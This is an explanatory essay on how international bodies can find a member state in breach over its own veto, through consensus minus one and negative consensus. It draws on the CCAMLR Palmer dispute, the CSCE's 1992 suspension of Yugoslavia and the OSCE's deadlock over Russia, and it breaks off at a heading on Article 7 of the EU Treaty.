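# Consensus minus one and negative consensus: deciding that a state has broken a treaty when it would veto the finding

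## How can an accused state block a finding against itself?

Many organisations of states act by ordinary consensus, so an accused state can block a finding against itself simply by objecting. Two other decision rules allow an organisation to find a member in breach of its obligations despite that member's objection. Under consensus minus one, the other members disregard the accused state's objection. Under negative consensus, also called reverse consensus, a decision passes unless every member objects, so the accused state cannot block it alone. Governments wrote both rules in the 1990s, the first for European security and the second for world trade. Any treaty limiting the development of advanced AI would also face the problem of accused states blocking findings, since the few states able to break it would probably sit on the body that judged them.

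### Unanimity and consensus

Under a unanimity rule, every member must vote in favour. International organisations commonly worked this way before consensus spread, as Footer explains in *The Role of Consensus in GATT/WTO Decision-making* (1997). The rationale was that states are equal in law, a doctrine called sovereign equality, so nobody may impose a decision on a state against its will. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty from which the World Trade Organization (WTO) grew, required unanimity to change its most basic articles.

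Consensus is less demanding because a decision passes if no member formally objects, and nobody has to vote for it. The WTO counts only objections from members present at the meeting. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states, defines consensus as the absence of any objection. Its rules also allow a "silence procedure", in which a text passes if nobody has objected by a deadline.

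Suppose a body has twenty members. Twelve favour a proposal, five dislike it mildly and say nothing, and three have not sent anyone. Under unanimity the proposal fails. Under consensus it passes unless one of the five objects. Consensus therefore lets a body act when some governments would rather not put their name to a decision but do not care enough to stop it. A state facing a formal accusation nearly always cares enough to object, and it can block the finding under either rule.

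### Three steps, and a veto at each

Judging compliance involves three steps, and a treaty can put each under a different decision rule.

Somebody first has to establish the facts, such as whether a ship was where its owner said it was or whether a factory made what its government declared. The organisation can then make a finding, which is a formal conclusion that the state has broken its obligations. It may follow the finding with a consequence, such as a suspension, a blacklisting or the loss of some benefit, or it may do nothing further.

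Experts or judges often do the first step and draft the second. A political body may still need to adopt their report, that is, accept it as its own and give it legal or political effect. Without adoption, the report remains the opinion of the people who wrote it, even if it is entirely correct.

An accused state can stop the process by vetoing any one step, but a late veto helps it less than an early one. If it blocks only the consequence, the finding stays on the record and other states can cite it. Blocking the finding itself lets the state keep saying that nobody has shown it did anything wrong. It may not need a vote to block the first step, gathering evidence, because it often holds the evidence.

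### The case of the *Palmer*

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing in the Southern Ocean under a 1980 convention and decides matters of substance by consensus. It keeps a list of ships from treaty states that it judges to have fished illegally. Listing would effectively bar a ship from the area, as Goldsworthy explains in *Consensus decision-making in CCAMLR* (2022), so the Commission makes the finding and imposes the consequence in a single decision.

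On 19 January 2020 a New Zealand patrol aircraft spotted the Russian-flagged *Palmer* in a closed fishery in the Ross Sea region. The ship was moving slowly over a productive fishing ground, but its satellite tracking data put it nearly 800 nautical miles away. New Zealand concluded that the *Palmer* had falsified the data in order to fish there, and proposed it for the list.

CCAMLR's *Report of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Commission* (2020) records the argument that followed. Russia said that its own investigation, which included an inspection in the Korean port of Busan, had found no violation. It said that the photographs showed signs of changes made the day after the flight, and that CCAMLR's inspection system did not cover aerial patrols. New Zealand replied that the metadata giving the time and position were embedded automatically, and that Russia already had the full-resolution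 images. Verified tracking records might have settled this. Russia said it had given them to CCAMLR's secretariat, but it did not permit their publication, according to Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings*. Russia also insisted on "neutral evidence", which in its view an accuser could not provide.

When CCAMLR's members met online from 27 to 30 October 2020, New Zealand and the European Union wanted the ship on the list, and the United States wanted it kept out of the next season's fishery. China came closest to taking Russia's side, remarking that CCAMLR had no rules for aerial surveillance, but it also thanked New Zealand for its work against illegal fishing. Russia's objection was enough to block the listing.

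The other members then made a milder request, asking Russia to withdraw the *Palmer*'s notification to fish in the Ross Sea that season. Russia refused. It could also have vetoed the measures opening those waters, which needed consensus, and so kept everyone else's boats out too. The others adopted the measures and agreed on a group to exchange information about the case. Goldsworthy assumes that they gave way because of Russia's veto over the measures, an inference about motives that fits what they did. Nobody set the group up, according to the Delegation of New Zealand's *Summary of information regarding the activities of the Russian-flagged fishing vessel Palmer*. CCAMLR's *Report of the Standing Committee on Implementation and Compliance (SCIC)* (2021) shows that a year later New Zealand and the United States were still asking for the tracking data, the catch data and the observer's records,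 and Russia for the original photographs.

Russia had also kept the *Strela* and the *Zarya* off the list in 2003 and the *Volna* in 2006. The members can list a ship when its flag state (the state that registers it) does not block the listing. In 2021 they agreed to list the South African *El Shaddai* over fishing in 2015 and 2016, although South Africa had not finished its own investigation. ASOC (2022), a coalition of environmental groups, counted that listing among the year's successes and the lack of an official report on the *Palmer* among the failures.

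Russia's complaint of double standards deserves some weight. At the 2020 meeting it proposed considering two Australian ships for the same list because they had fished with one international observer aboard instead of the required two. Australia had reported this itself, blamed the pandemic and accepted a rating of non-compliance, but it strongly rejected the label of illegal fishing, and several members agreed. The two cases look very different in seriousness. Still, in both, governments with interests in the fishery were judging one another, and there was no neutral body to examine the photographs or tracking data and give a ruling. While Russia objected, CCAMLR could not decide whether the *Palmer* had fished illegally.

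Requiring consensus also affects undisputed cases. In 2021, CCAMLR's compliance committee looked at 77 possible incidents and agreed on how to rate some of them, but it could not adopt its report because that required consensus on the whole report.

### Why organisations keep consensus

Governments defend the consensus rule despite results like these. Van den Bossche, who once chaired the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, sets out the case for it in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (2025). Consensus gives every member an equal voice, at least in theory, whatever its size, and pushes negotiators towards compromise. Its most important benefit, in this account, is that it makes decisions more legitimate and more likely to be carried out, because a minority outvoted on a vital national interest will probably not comply. Van den Bossche asserts this last point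 without testing it, but it is plausible for large states, which can often ignore a decision with few consequences.

Consensus also makes membership safe, because a government that nobody can outvote risks little by joining and has little reason to leave. This matters most for powerful states whose absence would make a treaty pointless. The Antarctic commission inherited its rule from the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties disagreed about who owned the continent and could hardly have let a majority decide. In 2016 the commission created a very large marine reserve in the Ross Sea after granting China an exploratory krill fishing zone and an expiry date for the reserve, concessions that also brought Russia in. A majority could perhaps have created a stricter reserve, but two important fishing nations would have remained outside it.

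The overall record is better than the *Palmer* case suggests. Goldsworthy found that CCAMLR's members accepted most of the proposals they submitted between 1982 and 2019, usually after amendment and within two meetings. The failures mostly concern climate change, marine reserves and members' own violations. In 2022, China and Russia blocked three proposed reserves for the sixth year running. Italy's commissioner summed up the rule in Mongabay's *Negotiations to conserve Antarctic Ocean end in stalemate on many issues* (2022), saying, "If one disagrees, nothing is decided". Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reported that the reserves failed again three years later.

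Most of these arguments defend consensus for making rules much better than they defend it for applying them. A state that objects to a new reserve is refusing a new obligation, but Russia had already accepted the rule against fishing in closed waters, and the open question was whether one of its ships had broken it. The argument from compliance is also weaker here, because although an unwilling state may ignore a finding against it, consensus lets that state block the finding altogether.

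### Ways past the objection

Outside reviewers proposed the same distinction for CCAMLR more than a decade before the *Palmer* dispute. CCAMLR's *Performance Review Panel Report* (2008) kept consensus for making rules but proposed other procedures for deciding whether members had followed them, including whether a ship belonged on the illegal-fishing list. The state concerned could abstain, a majority could decide, or a panel of independent experts could give a binding ruling, possibly one that the commission could overturn only by consensus. The reviewers preferred any of these to the convention's existing dispute procedure, under which a state can refuse to go to court or arbitration. In March 2018, CCAMLR's web page *Decision-making* still listed these ideas as "not yet considered".

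Abstention by the state concerned comes close to consensus minus one. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE, now the OSCE) adopted that rule in 1992 for gross violations and used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia. Every other member must still go along, so an ally, called a shielding state, can object on the accused state's behalf. CCAMLR has a precedent for disregarding one member's objection. At the same meeting that failed to list the *Palmer*, it agreed that Brazil could not block a consensus because Brazil was more than two years behind with its contributions.

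Negative consensus reverses the default. Ordinarily, a proposal takes effect only if the members agree to it. Under a reversed default, it takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it, and negative consensus is the extreme case, in which all of them must do so. The WTO has adopted dispute rulings this way since 1995. The losing state can object, but to stop the ruling it would have to win over every other member, including the one that brought the complaint.

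Majority voting, the third remedy, looks the simplest because the accused state can be outvoted. The WTO's founding agreement already permits a vote when consensus fails, but Van den Bossche identifies very few such votes, one of them on Ecuador's accession in the 1990s. The African, Caribbean and Pacific members call consensus "non-negotiable" because they see it as protecting the smallest and poorest states from the strong. The OSCE accepts majority votes in its Parliamentary Assembly and in an associated court of conciliation, but the four bodies in which its governments take decisions still decide by consensus.

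Schermers and Blokker, two scholars of international organisations quoted by Footer, explain that people within a country accept losing votes because they share basic values with the winners and expect to win at other times. States in a divided organisation may have neither reason to accept defeat. A government that expects to lose every important vote to the same bloc has good reason to refuse the rule from the start. It has more to worry about when the vote is about its own guilt, since a hostile majority could convict it on thin evidence. The head of Russia's delegation made this kind of complaint about the *Palmer* affair, describing it as a calculated attack in response to Russia's opposition to Western proposals for marine reserves.

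## What did consensus minus one allow, and how was it used against Yugoslavia?

The CSCE began in the 1970s as a series of diplomatic meetings between the two Cold War blocs and Europe's neutral states. Its members made commitments about borders, the use of force and human rights, starting with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. These commitments are politically but not legally binding, so a state that breaks one answers to the other governments, not to a court.

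Members had considered ways around a lone objector well before 1992. In July 1983, Malta held up the closing document of a meeting in Madrid. *A Contested Consensus Rule* (Zagorski, 2022) reports that the other 34 states considered endorsing the agreed text in separate national statements, which would have left the consensus rule formally intact. Malta gave way in September, so the statements were not needed.

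War broke out in Yugoslavia in 1991, and the Yugoslav delegation blocked CSCE documents on the crisis for a long time, according to Augustín's *The Helsinki Process during the CSCE Chairmanship* (2023), a history based on the organisation's archives and on interviews. The CSCE's foreign ministers responded by adopting consensus minus one in Prague on 30 and 31 January 1992. Adopting the rule itself required consensus, so Yugoslavia must have let it pass.

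### What paragraph 16 permits

The whole rule is in paragraph 16 of the Prague Document, printed in the CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992). It allows the other members to take "appropriate action" over the accused state's objection if that state has committed "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its CSCE commitments. The ministers defined none of these words. On their ordinary meaning, a breach would not qualify if the facts were in real doubt, if it was minor, or if the state was already correcting it. The rule's stated purpose is to safeguard human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a government accused of something else, such as hiding a military exercise, could argue that the rule did not apply.

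The rule also limits members to political declarations and other political steps that apply outside the accused state's territory. They can condemn a government or shut its diplomats out of a meeting in Vienna, but they cannot use the rule to send observers across its border. Zagorski notes that it gave them no means of enforcement. Václav Havel, the Czechoslovak president, had asked the same Prague meeting for much more, including giving CSCE documents the force of treaties and imposing sanctions on states that broke them.

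The Council, made up of the foreign ministers, could invoke the rule. So could the Committee of Senior Officials, which acted for the Council between its sessions and was to meet at least every three months. The body that acted also decided whether the violations were clear, gross and uncorrected. Paragraph 16 did not require an investigation, a hearing or an expert report first, and it provided no appeal. In practice, the test was met when every member except the accused state agreed that it was.

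The rule protects an innocent state fairly well, since its friends would all have to join in condemning it, but it does much less to ensure that members examine the evidence carefully. The ministers asked a follow-up meeting in Helsinki later that year to work out how to apply the rule, but Zagorski reports that nobody pursued this.

### From losing a veto to losing a seat

By the spring of 1992 the war had spread to Bosnia and Herzegovina. On 12 May the Committee of Senior Officials met in emergency session and condemned the Yugoslav government for its lack of commitment to ending the violence. In the decision that followed, quoted in *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (Perry, 1998), the Committee repeated the phrase "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" and resolved to act on the crisis without Yugoslavia's consent until 30 June. Yugoslavia kept its seat and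 could still veto decisions unconnected with the crisis.

The Yugoslav foreign ministry protested the same day, in a statement that Djoric (1992) transmitted to the United Nations in *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Charge d'affaires a.i*. The ministry complained that the CSCE was turning into a forum for "accusations and punishment" and called the declaration unfair. Citing paragraph 16, it conceded that Yugoslavia "could neither accept it nor prevent its adoption". The rule thus worked as intended, since the declaration was adopted over the accused state's objection. The ministry also described the outcome as a compromise after "long and arduous negotiations" over Yugoslavia's membership, and apparently thanked the governments that had resisted expelling it. Those governments softened the decision but did not block it.

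The fighting went on, and in July the Committee suspended Yugoslavia altogether, barring its representatives from the upcoming Helsinki summit and all later meetings. The date was almost certainly 8 July, since the decision kept Yugoslavia out of a summit that began on the 9th. Simic, in *The OSCE and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, gives that date, as does a note to a 1994 CSCE military agreement, reprinted by IFSH (1997). Perry gives 10 July, and 12 July in a footnote. According to the OSCE's *Helsinki Summit*, the heads of state and government confirmed the suspension after the Committee's decision, which probably explains the later date.

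The Committee was to review the suspension by 13 October, which was another compromise. The Christian Science Monitor's *CSCE Stalls Over Use of Force in Yugoslavia* reported that the United States and Germany had wanted Belgrade out until it lived up to CSCE principles, but had to settle for three months.

Even without Yugoslavia, the remaining members struggled to agree. The newspaper reported that a separate declaration on the crisis passed only in the closing minutes of the summit. It was weaker than recent statements by the European Community and the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies, and it did not mention using military means, if necessary, to get aid into Bosnia. Despite the change made in January, Klaus Kinkel, the German foreign minister, still named consensus as one of the CSCE's two main problems, along with the number of members, then 52.

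Simic, who presents the view from Belgrade, reports the criticism that the suspension had no legal or political basis because no CSCE document provided for suspending anyone. This criticism seems weak, because "other political steps" is a broad phrase and excluding a delegation from a meeting in Finland plainly applies outside Yugoslav territory. The complaint of bias is harder to dismiss. Simic writes that Yugoslav scholars thought the CSCE had taken one side and failed to censure Croatia's intervention in Bosnia. They also objected that it spoke of Yugoslav "aggression", a word the UN Security Council had avoided in its resolutions on the Bosnian war. None of this shows that Belgrade was innocent, but the members had no independent ruling to cite in reply, because no neutral body had applied the test in paragraph 16.

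Consensus minus one has been used only against Yugoslavia, but more than once, although the OSCE and others often count the July suspension as its only use. The decision of 12 May invoked the rule, and Simic says that a declaration of 20 May also rested on it. Simic also counts the admission of Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia to the CSCE earlier that year without Yugoslavia's consent. That example is more doubtful, because paragraph 16 covers only responses to violations, and admitting a new member is not one.

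### Why nobody shielded Belgrade

A single objection from any member other than Yugoslavia would have prevented the suspension. Russia was the most obvious state to object. Perry calls it the most notable of Yugoslavia's traditional allies and says it generally favoured restoring Belgrade's seat in later years. Russia's reasons for not objecting in 1992 must be inferred, but the circumstances explain much of its decision.

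Russia had already accepted far harsher measures elsewhere. It could have vetoed Security Council resolution 757, which cut off trade with Yugoslavia, but did not. On 10 July the ministers of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, agreed to send ships and aircraft to monitor the embargo under resolutions 713 and 757 (WEU, 1992). Having allowed the trade ban, Russia would have gained little by defending Yugoslavia's seat at a conference.

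The suspension was also easy to accept. It was due for review within about three months, Yugoslavia lost no money or trade by it, and Belgrade's friends had already helped to weaken the May decision. A government that can weaken a measure through bargaining has less reason to veto it and take the blame alone.

Blame for the war was a consideration in the summer of 1992, and on 7 July the G7 leaders put the main responsibility on the Serbian leadership and the army it controlled (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Munich Economic Summit*, 1992). Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, was on good terms with those leaders and wanted their help. At the Helsinki summit he called nationalism a scourge, according to a Swiss minister's note from the time (Ogi 2023, *KSZE-Gipfel von Helsinki (9./10. Juli 1992)*). By the next CSCE summit, in Budapest in 1994, Russia was much less accommodating, according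 to The Moscow Times' *Russia Prevents Summit Accord*. It was also asking the UN to consider easing its sanctions on Yugoslavia.

The dispute over who had inherited the old Yugoslavia probably helped as well. After four of its six republics had left, the other two, Serbia and Montenegro, adopted a constitution for a new Federal Republic of Yugoslavia on 27 April 1992. The Permanent Mission of Yugoslavia in Geneva told international organisations that this was the same state under a "continuing personality", which would entitle it to keep the old one's seats. The European Community refused to accept this, as the British delegate explained in a statement in UNEP's *Statement on the question of Yugoslavia*. In September the UN General Assembly found that the new federation could not automatically continue the old one's membership.

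CSCE members did not settle in 1992 whether Serbia and Montenegro was Yugoslavia's successor state. Perry found that their documents began to refer to "Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro)" in July, while the nameplate at meetings still read "Yugoslavia". Albania stated for the record that using the new name did not mean recognizing the country as the successor state.

This uncertainty made the suspension easier to accept. A government that disliked excluding a member could reason that Yugoslavia's claim to its seat was in doubt anyway, and that the precedent would hardly threaten an ordinary state. The breakup had also given seats to some of Belgrade's accusers. According to Ogi's note, Alija Izetbegović, the Bosnian president, asked for the summit's declaration on Yugoslavia and pleaded at the summit for more than humanitarian aid.

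### A three-month suspension that lasted eight years

In September, November and December 1992 and in August 1993, the Committee decided to keep the suspension in force. The December decision matters most because it replaced the fixed review date with a promise to review the suspension "as appropriate".

The suspension had no end date, and lifting it also took consensus. A single government could therefore block Yugoslavia's return, as one could have blocked the suspension that July. Simic thought the other former Yugoslav republics and Albania would probably have an interest in keeping Yugoslavia out. The OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* dates Yugoslavia's return to 7 November 2000, a month after its president, Slobodan Milošević, fell from power.

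According to Perry, the suspension barred Yugoslavia's diplomats from attending meetings or taking part in debates, but they still received every OSCE document in their own pigeon-hole and could circulate papers to the other delegations. Yugoslavia remained bound by its commitments, and the organisation went on charging it 0.55% of the budget. Yugoslavia had paid nothing since 1994, and by August 1998 it owed about 13.3 million Austrian schillings, roughly a million US dollars. The suspension did not automatically affect its place in any other organisation. The UN sanctions, which did far more damage, were separate.

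### The missions to Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina

The suspension did its most serious damage inside Yugoslavia. In August 1992 the Committee set up long-term missions, the first of their kind, in three regions with large minorities where it feared the war might spread. Kosovo had an Albanian majority, Sandjak had many Muslims and Vojvodina had many Hungarians. The observers arrived in September. The missions depended on Belgrade's permission because paragraph 16 allows action only outside the state concerned.

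Yugoslavia agreed to the missions although it was already suspended. It signed a memorandum on their work on 28 October and later agreed to one renewal. In 1993, still suspended, it ended their mandate, and Simic gives the suspension as the reason. Belgrade may have had other motives for removing foreign observers from Kosovo, but the order of events is consistent with Yugoslavia cooperating while it could hope for an early return and stopping once the suspension had become open-ended.

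The two sides then disagreed for years about whether the missions' return or Yugoslavia's readmission should come first. In 1993 the CSCE made the return of the missions the basic condition for readmission. In talks in July 1998 Yugoslavia said that it would allow them back once the suspension ended, and pointed out that all the OSCE's other missions were in participating states. That August, in Warsaw, it proposed that both happen at once. The OSCE refused. It also wanted Belgrade to accept a mission by Felipe González, a former Spanish prime minister, and to apply for membership like any new state, which would have meant giving up its claim to the old seat.

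By then there was fighting in Kosovo. In October 1998, with NATO threatening air strikes, Milošević agreed with the American envoy Richard Holbrooke that the OSCE could send 2,000 unarmed verifiers there. Perry notes that the agreement did not mention Yugoslavia's status in the OSCE. The organisation returned to Kosovo without lifting the suspension, but it is hard to credit the suspension for that return.

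### Was the suspension worth it?

Perry wrote during that crisis and set out the arguments diplomats were making. Those who wanted to keep the suspension said that Belgrade was still violating the standards it had been suspended for breaching, now in Kosovo. They argued that if it were let back in without changing its behaviour, every other member would conclude that the commitments were optional. They also worried that Yugoslavia would use its restored veto to block OSCE action in the region.

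Opponents replied that the OSCE was criticising Belgrade in its absence, and that a government is less likely to act on complaints it never hears. Belgrade had also joined the organisation voluntarily and wanted to return. Some favoured keeping the status quo because a formal debate might end without consensus and expose the members' divisions.

Perry concluded against the policy, arguing that it had achieved little beyond possibly giving the OSCE the moral high ground, that it had not significantly changed Belgrade's behaviour, and that the statements on Kosovo amounted to "preaching to the converted". The evidence supports most of this, although nobody could isolate the effect of one suspension from those of the war, UN sanctions and peace negotiations going on at the same time. Perry's criticism also concerns only whether the suspension changed behaviour. Consensus minus one did succeed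 in putting a formal condemnation on record over Yugoslavia's objection, in a single meeting in May 1992.

Under Perry's proposal, Yugoslavia would have applied as a new member and regained full rights. If it then blocked action in its own region, the other members could have invoked consensus minus one again, but only on regional matters. This closely resembles the arrangement of 12 May 1992, when Yugoslavia could hear and answer the charges but could not stop the decision.

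Each new use of the rule would have needed the agreement of every state except Yugoslavia, including Russia, which had become much more protective of Belgrade since 1992. While the suspension lasted, Yugoslavia had no veto, so the other states did not need Russia's agreement to override one. Supporters of the suspension therefore had a practical reason to keep it, even if they accepted that it was not changing Belgrade's behaviour.

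### Directed conciliation

In December 1992 the CSCE's foreign ministers added a related procedure called directed conciliation, or "consensus minus two". It allowed the ministers to instruct two states in a dispute to seek conciliation even if both objected. In conciliation, a third party hears both sides and suggests a settlement, which either side can reject.

The new power modified the Valletta Mechanism, a procedure for settling disputes peacefully that experts had drawn up in Malta in early 1991. It was part of a wider effort that year. In October, experts in Geneva had completed a convention creating a court of conciliation and arbitration for states that chose to join.

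Directed conciliation disregards two objections, one more than consensus minus one, and does not require proof of a gross violation first. But it does not produce a finding. In a dispute like the one over the *Palmer*, it could have brought Russia and New Zealand before a neutral third party, which the Antarctic commission never managed to do. Russia could then have rejected whatever the third party proposed.

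The ministers have never used directed conciliation. One likely reason is that it still requires the agreement of every member outside the dispute, and it can produce only a proposal that either side may refuse. Zagorski describes the Valletta Mechanism and the court as dormant too.

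## Why has consensus minus one been used only once, and what has replaced it?

Consensus minus one removes the accused state's veto, but a single other state can still block the decision on its behalf. No state was prepared to do this for Yugoslavia in 1992, but several would do it for Russia, which began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

### Could the OSCE have suspended Russia?

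A week after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bloed (2022), in *Suspend Russia from the OSCE?*, thought it clear that members could suspend Russia under the 1992 consensus-minus-one rule, which Russia itself had accepted. In practice, though, one other country, such as Belarus, could block this by refusing to join the consensus.

On 28 June 2022 Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, told an OSCE conference that Russia had broken all ten principles of the Helsinki Final Act and should not take part. If no suitable mechanism existed for removing Russia, he said, members should create one. But diplomats pointed out that a new procedure would itself need consensus (Liechtenstein, 2022, *Ukraine calls for suspending Russia from the OSCE*), so Russia could veto it. Ukrainian parliamentarians also proposed amendments in the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly aimed at getting Russia out, according to the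 Kyiv Post, but the Assembly does not decide which states belong to the OSCE.

Helga Schmid, then the OSCE's secretary general, said that the organisation had no mechanism it could use to suspend Russia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *OSCE head opposes Russia’s expulsion from organization*. Her claim is too strong, since the CSCE did suspend Yugoslavia. But the OSCE has no way to suspend a state that has a loyal ally among the members.

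Belarus, the obvious ally, had let Russian troops attack Ukraine from its territory. The two governments later emphasised that they were coordinating their positions in the OSCE, according to PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute. Liechtenstein also listed Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which belonged to a Russian-led military alliance, as likely objectors. Some had strong reasons to avoid a quarrel with Moscow. Friesendorf and Wolff (2022), in *Options for dealing with Russia in the OSCE*, noted that Armenia relied on Russia to restrain Azerbaijan and that Tajikistan hosted a Russian base.

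A UN vote gives some idea of how many OSCE members might have blocked a consensus-minus-one decision against Russia. On 7 April 2022 the General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24. Five OSCE members besides Russia voted against: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The motion passed comfortably because it needed only two-thirds of the votes cast, but any of the five could have stopped it under consensus minus one.

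Treating Belarus as a second accused state would not have helped much. The 1992 text refers to "the State concerned", in the singular, and the Central Asian governments could have objected anyway. The members could not have suspended Belarus first either, because Russia would have blocked the suspension.

By December 2023, Bujar Osmani, the foreign minister of North Macedonia and chair of the OSCE that year, considered the discussion of suspension "exhausted, at least for now" (Ukrainska Pravda, *OSCE chairman-in-office*, 2023). He explained that suspension needed the consent of 56 of the 57 members, and that some of the 56 wanted a forum that included countries they disagreed with.

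The second reason, lack of support, matters as much as the first. Several Western diplomats told Liechtenstein in mid-2022 that there was little support for expelling Russia. Belarus therefore never had to use its veto, and suspension would quite possibly have failed even if no state had shielded Russia.

### Keeping an adversary inside

Bloed's main argument against suspension was that the OSCE exists to give states with different values a place to talk. Russia had already lost its seat in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, and had almost no dialogue left with NATO. If the OSCE suspended it too, Russia would probably withdraw, and governments would then be criticising an absent state, as they had with Yugoslavia.

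Friesendorf and Wolff feared that Russia's allies would follow it out of the organisation, leaving a "rump OSCE". They accepted that meetings in Vienna had become a ritual exchange of accusations, but thought the meetings were still useful because each side learned the other's position at a time when Russia and NATO might go to war by accident. The Crisis Group, which researches ways to prevent wars, said that the OSCE was one of few organisations that could help carry out a ceasefire in Ukraine, where it had already run a large monitoring mission.

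Kuleba answered that Russia contributed nothing to European security "except ruin it". A critic interviewed by DW could not see the OSCE working effectively with Russia as a member. Events since then have given the critics some support. *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE's mounting challenges and struggle for relevance* (Liechtenstein, 2025) reported that American envoys held the serious negotiations over Ukraine in December 2025 at the Kremlin and in Miami, not in Vienna, where the OSCE is based. But the argument for keeping Russia in was mostly about what the OSCE could do after a ceasefire, and nobody has been able to test that yet.

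Suspending Russia would also have done less to free the organisation from vetoes than advocates of the move hoped, because Belarus could still have blocked the budget, the missions and the choice of chair.

### Five years without a new budget

Russia kept its seat and its veto. In 2021 it had already ended an OSCE mission that watched two crossings on its border with Ukraine. In March 2022 it refused to extend the Special Monitoring Mission, whose civilian observers had worked in Ukraine since 2014. That June it let the mandate of the OSCE's last office in the country lapse. The Jamestown Foundation's *The OSCE in Agony (Part One)* lists further vetoes that year, including one in February on a new dialogue about European security, which other members had offered as a way to negotiate with Russia.

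Members were already struggling to agree on a budget before the invasion. They agreed on the 2021 budget only in August of that year, a record delay according to Friesendorf, and then agreed on no other until March 2026. Russia was blocking the 2022 budget when Kuleba spoke. In the meantime the OSCE ran on "provisional twelfths", monthly payments based on its last approved budget of just over €138 million. These covered salaries, but the OSCE could not start new activities from its regular funds, and inflation reduced what the money could buy.

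Switzerland, which chaired the OSCE in 2026, brokered a budget after a five-year deadlock. The secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, spoke of "painful adjustments", according to Vindobona's *OSCE Ends Five-Year Budget Deadlock Under Swiss Leadership*. The members did not change the procedure that had caused the deadlock. Kantaria (2026) observes in *Consensus or Collapse?* that a single state can still block the next budget.

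Choosing a chair was similarly difficult. A different country leads the OSCE each year, and its foreign minister and diplomats convene the meetings and broker agreements. Russia blocked Estonia's bid for 2024, and the members settled on Malta only about a month before the term began. They approved Switzerland's chairmanship much earlier, through a silence procedure at the end of December 2024, a full year before its term (OSCE, 2025).

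States other than Russia have also used the veto this way. In July 2020, before the invasion, the OSCE lost its secretary general and the heads of its three main institutions all at once, after Azerbaijan and Tajikistan objected to reappointing some of them and other governments then refused to reappoint the rest.

The foreign ministers' meeting in Vienna in December 2025 ended without a budget or a chair for 2027. It adopted two decisions (OSCE, 2025). One closed the structures for mediating between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had made peace with American help, and the other set the time and place of the next meeting.

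That next meeting took place in Lugano, Switzerland, on 3 and 4 December 2026. Only 20 of the 57 members sent ministers, down from about 40 the year before, according to Observador's *OSCE está em crise e futuro depende de Rússia e EUA* (2026). The American and Russian foreign ministers both stayed away. Delegates reached some agreements, including on the prevention of torture and the security implications of new technologies, according to Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026). They again failed to choose a chair for 2027.

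Switzerland had proposed naming the next three chairs together, presumably because a package would give more governments something they wanted. In November it said that a large majority of members supported the plan. La Télé's *Conseil ministériel de l'OSCE* (2026) reported that Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway had offered to serve. PAN.am's *Armenia, Azerbaijan and four other countries seek OSCE chairmanship* (2026) put the number of candidates at six, and Euronews' *ΟΑΣΕ* (2026) named Cyprus as one. No candidate had every member's support. Neither La Télé nor Ticinonews identified the governments that objected, so their reports don't justify blaming Russia alone.

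Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss official who closed the meeting, warned that without a chair there would be no Permanent Council, no committee meetings and no decisions (Noovo Info, *L'OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence*, 2026). Members' ambassadors meet every week in the Permanent Council. Switzerland's term as chair ends on 31 December, and talks were to continue in Vienna the following week (Ziegler, *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country*, 2026).

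### Who still defends the consensus rule?

Russia defends consensus most openly. In December 2025 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, warned that without consensus the OSCE "will lose its reason for existence", in remarks reprinted by Pan African News (2025). Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's envoy to the OSCE, said in November 2026 that Russian membership would become pointless if the others finally abandoned the principle, according to RT's *Полянский* (2026). These statements are partly bargaining, but they also suit Russia's interests, because it gains far more from being able to stop decisions than from any the organisation might take without it.

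Belarusian officials have focused on membership. After a British parliamentarian proposed expelling Russia and Belarus, the Belarusian MP Andrej Savinych replied that the OSCE would lose all meaning without them and that its remaining members could meet at NATO headquarters, as reported in Pozirk's *Expulsion of Russia, Belarus to make OSCE meaningless*. Belarus also has an interest in the consensus rule, since it would be a likely target of any procedure for acting without an accused state's consent.

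The United States has demanded large changes to the OSCE but not to its decision rule. The U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *Plenary Statement* (2025), delivered at the Vienna ministerial, called for budget cuts of at least €15 million and threatened to reconsider American participation, but did not mention consensus. It argued that monitoring works only with the "full cooperation of the states involved" and that the OSCE should stop sidelining the actors it needed for peace. A government that holds these views is unlikely to lead an effort to override an accused state. Bloed (2025), in *Reform of the OSCE*, saw a surprising overlap between the American position and long-standing Russian complaints, and noted that the Americans, too, were threatening to block the budget. After the budget passed, the U.S. Mission's *U.S. Statement for the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2026) was warmer, describing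 the budget as proof that the OSCE could reform.

Western European governments condemn the way Russia uses its veto, but they have mostly tried to limit the damage without abolishing the consensus rule. For example, a reform text from the Troika (the previous, current and next chairs), reprinted by Alb Spirit, suggested two-year budgets, better fallback arrangements when members fail to agree on a budget, and possibly a fixed rotation of chairs, which would have prevented the Lugano dispute. Adopting any of these reforms would itself require consensus.

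Western governments have moved some work outside the consensus rule. After the Ukraine office closed, donors paid for a replacement programme through voluntary contributions, which do not need every member's approval. Poland, as chair in 2022, called a human rights conference on its own authority when Russia would not agree to the usual one. Documents from such events do not count as OSCE documents, as Friesendorf and Wolff explain. These methods keep staff employed and discussions going, but they cannot produce a finding by the organisation.

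### Article 7 of the EU Treaty

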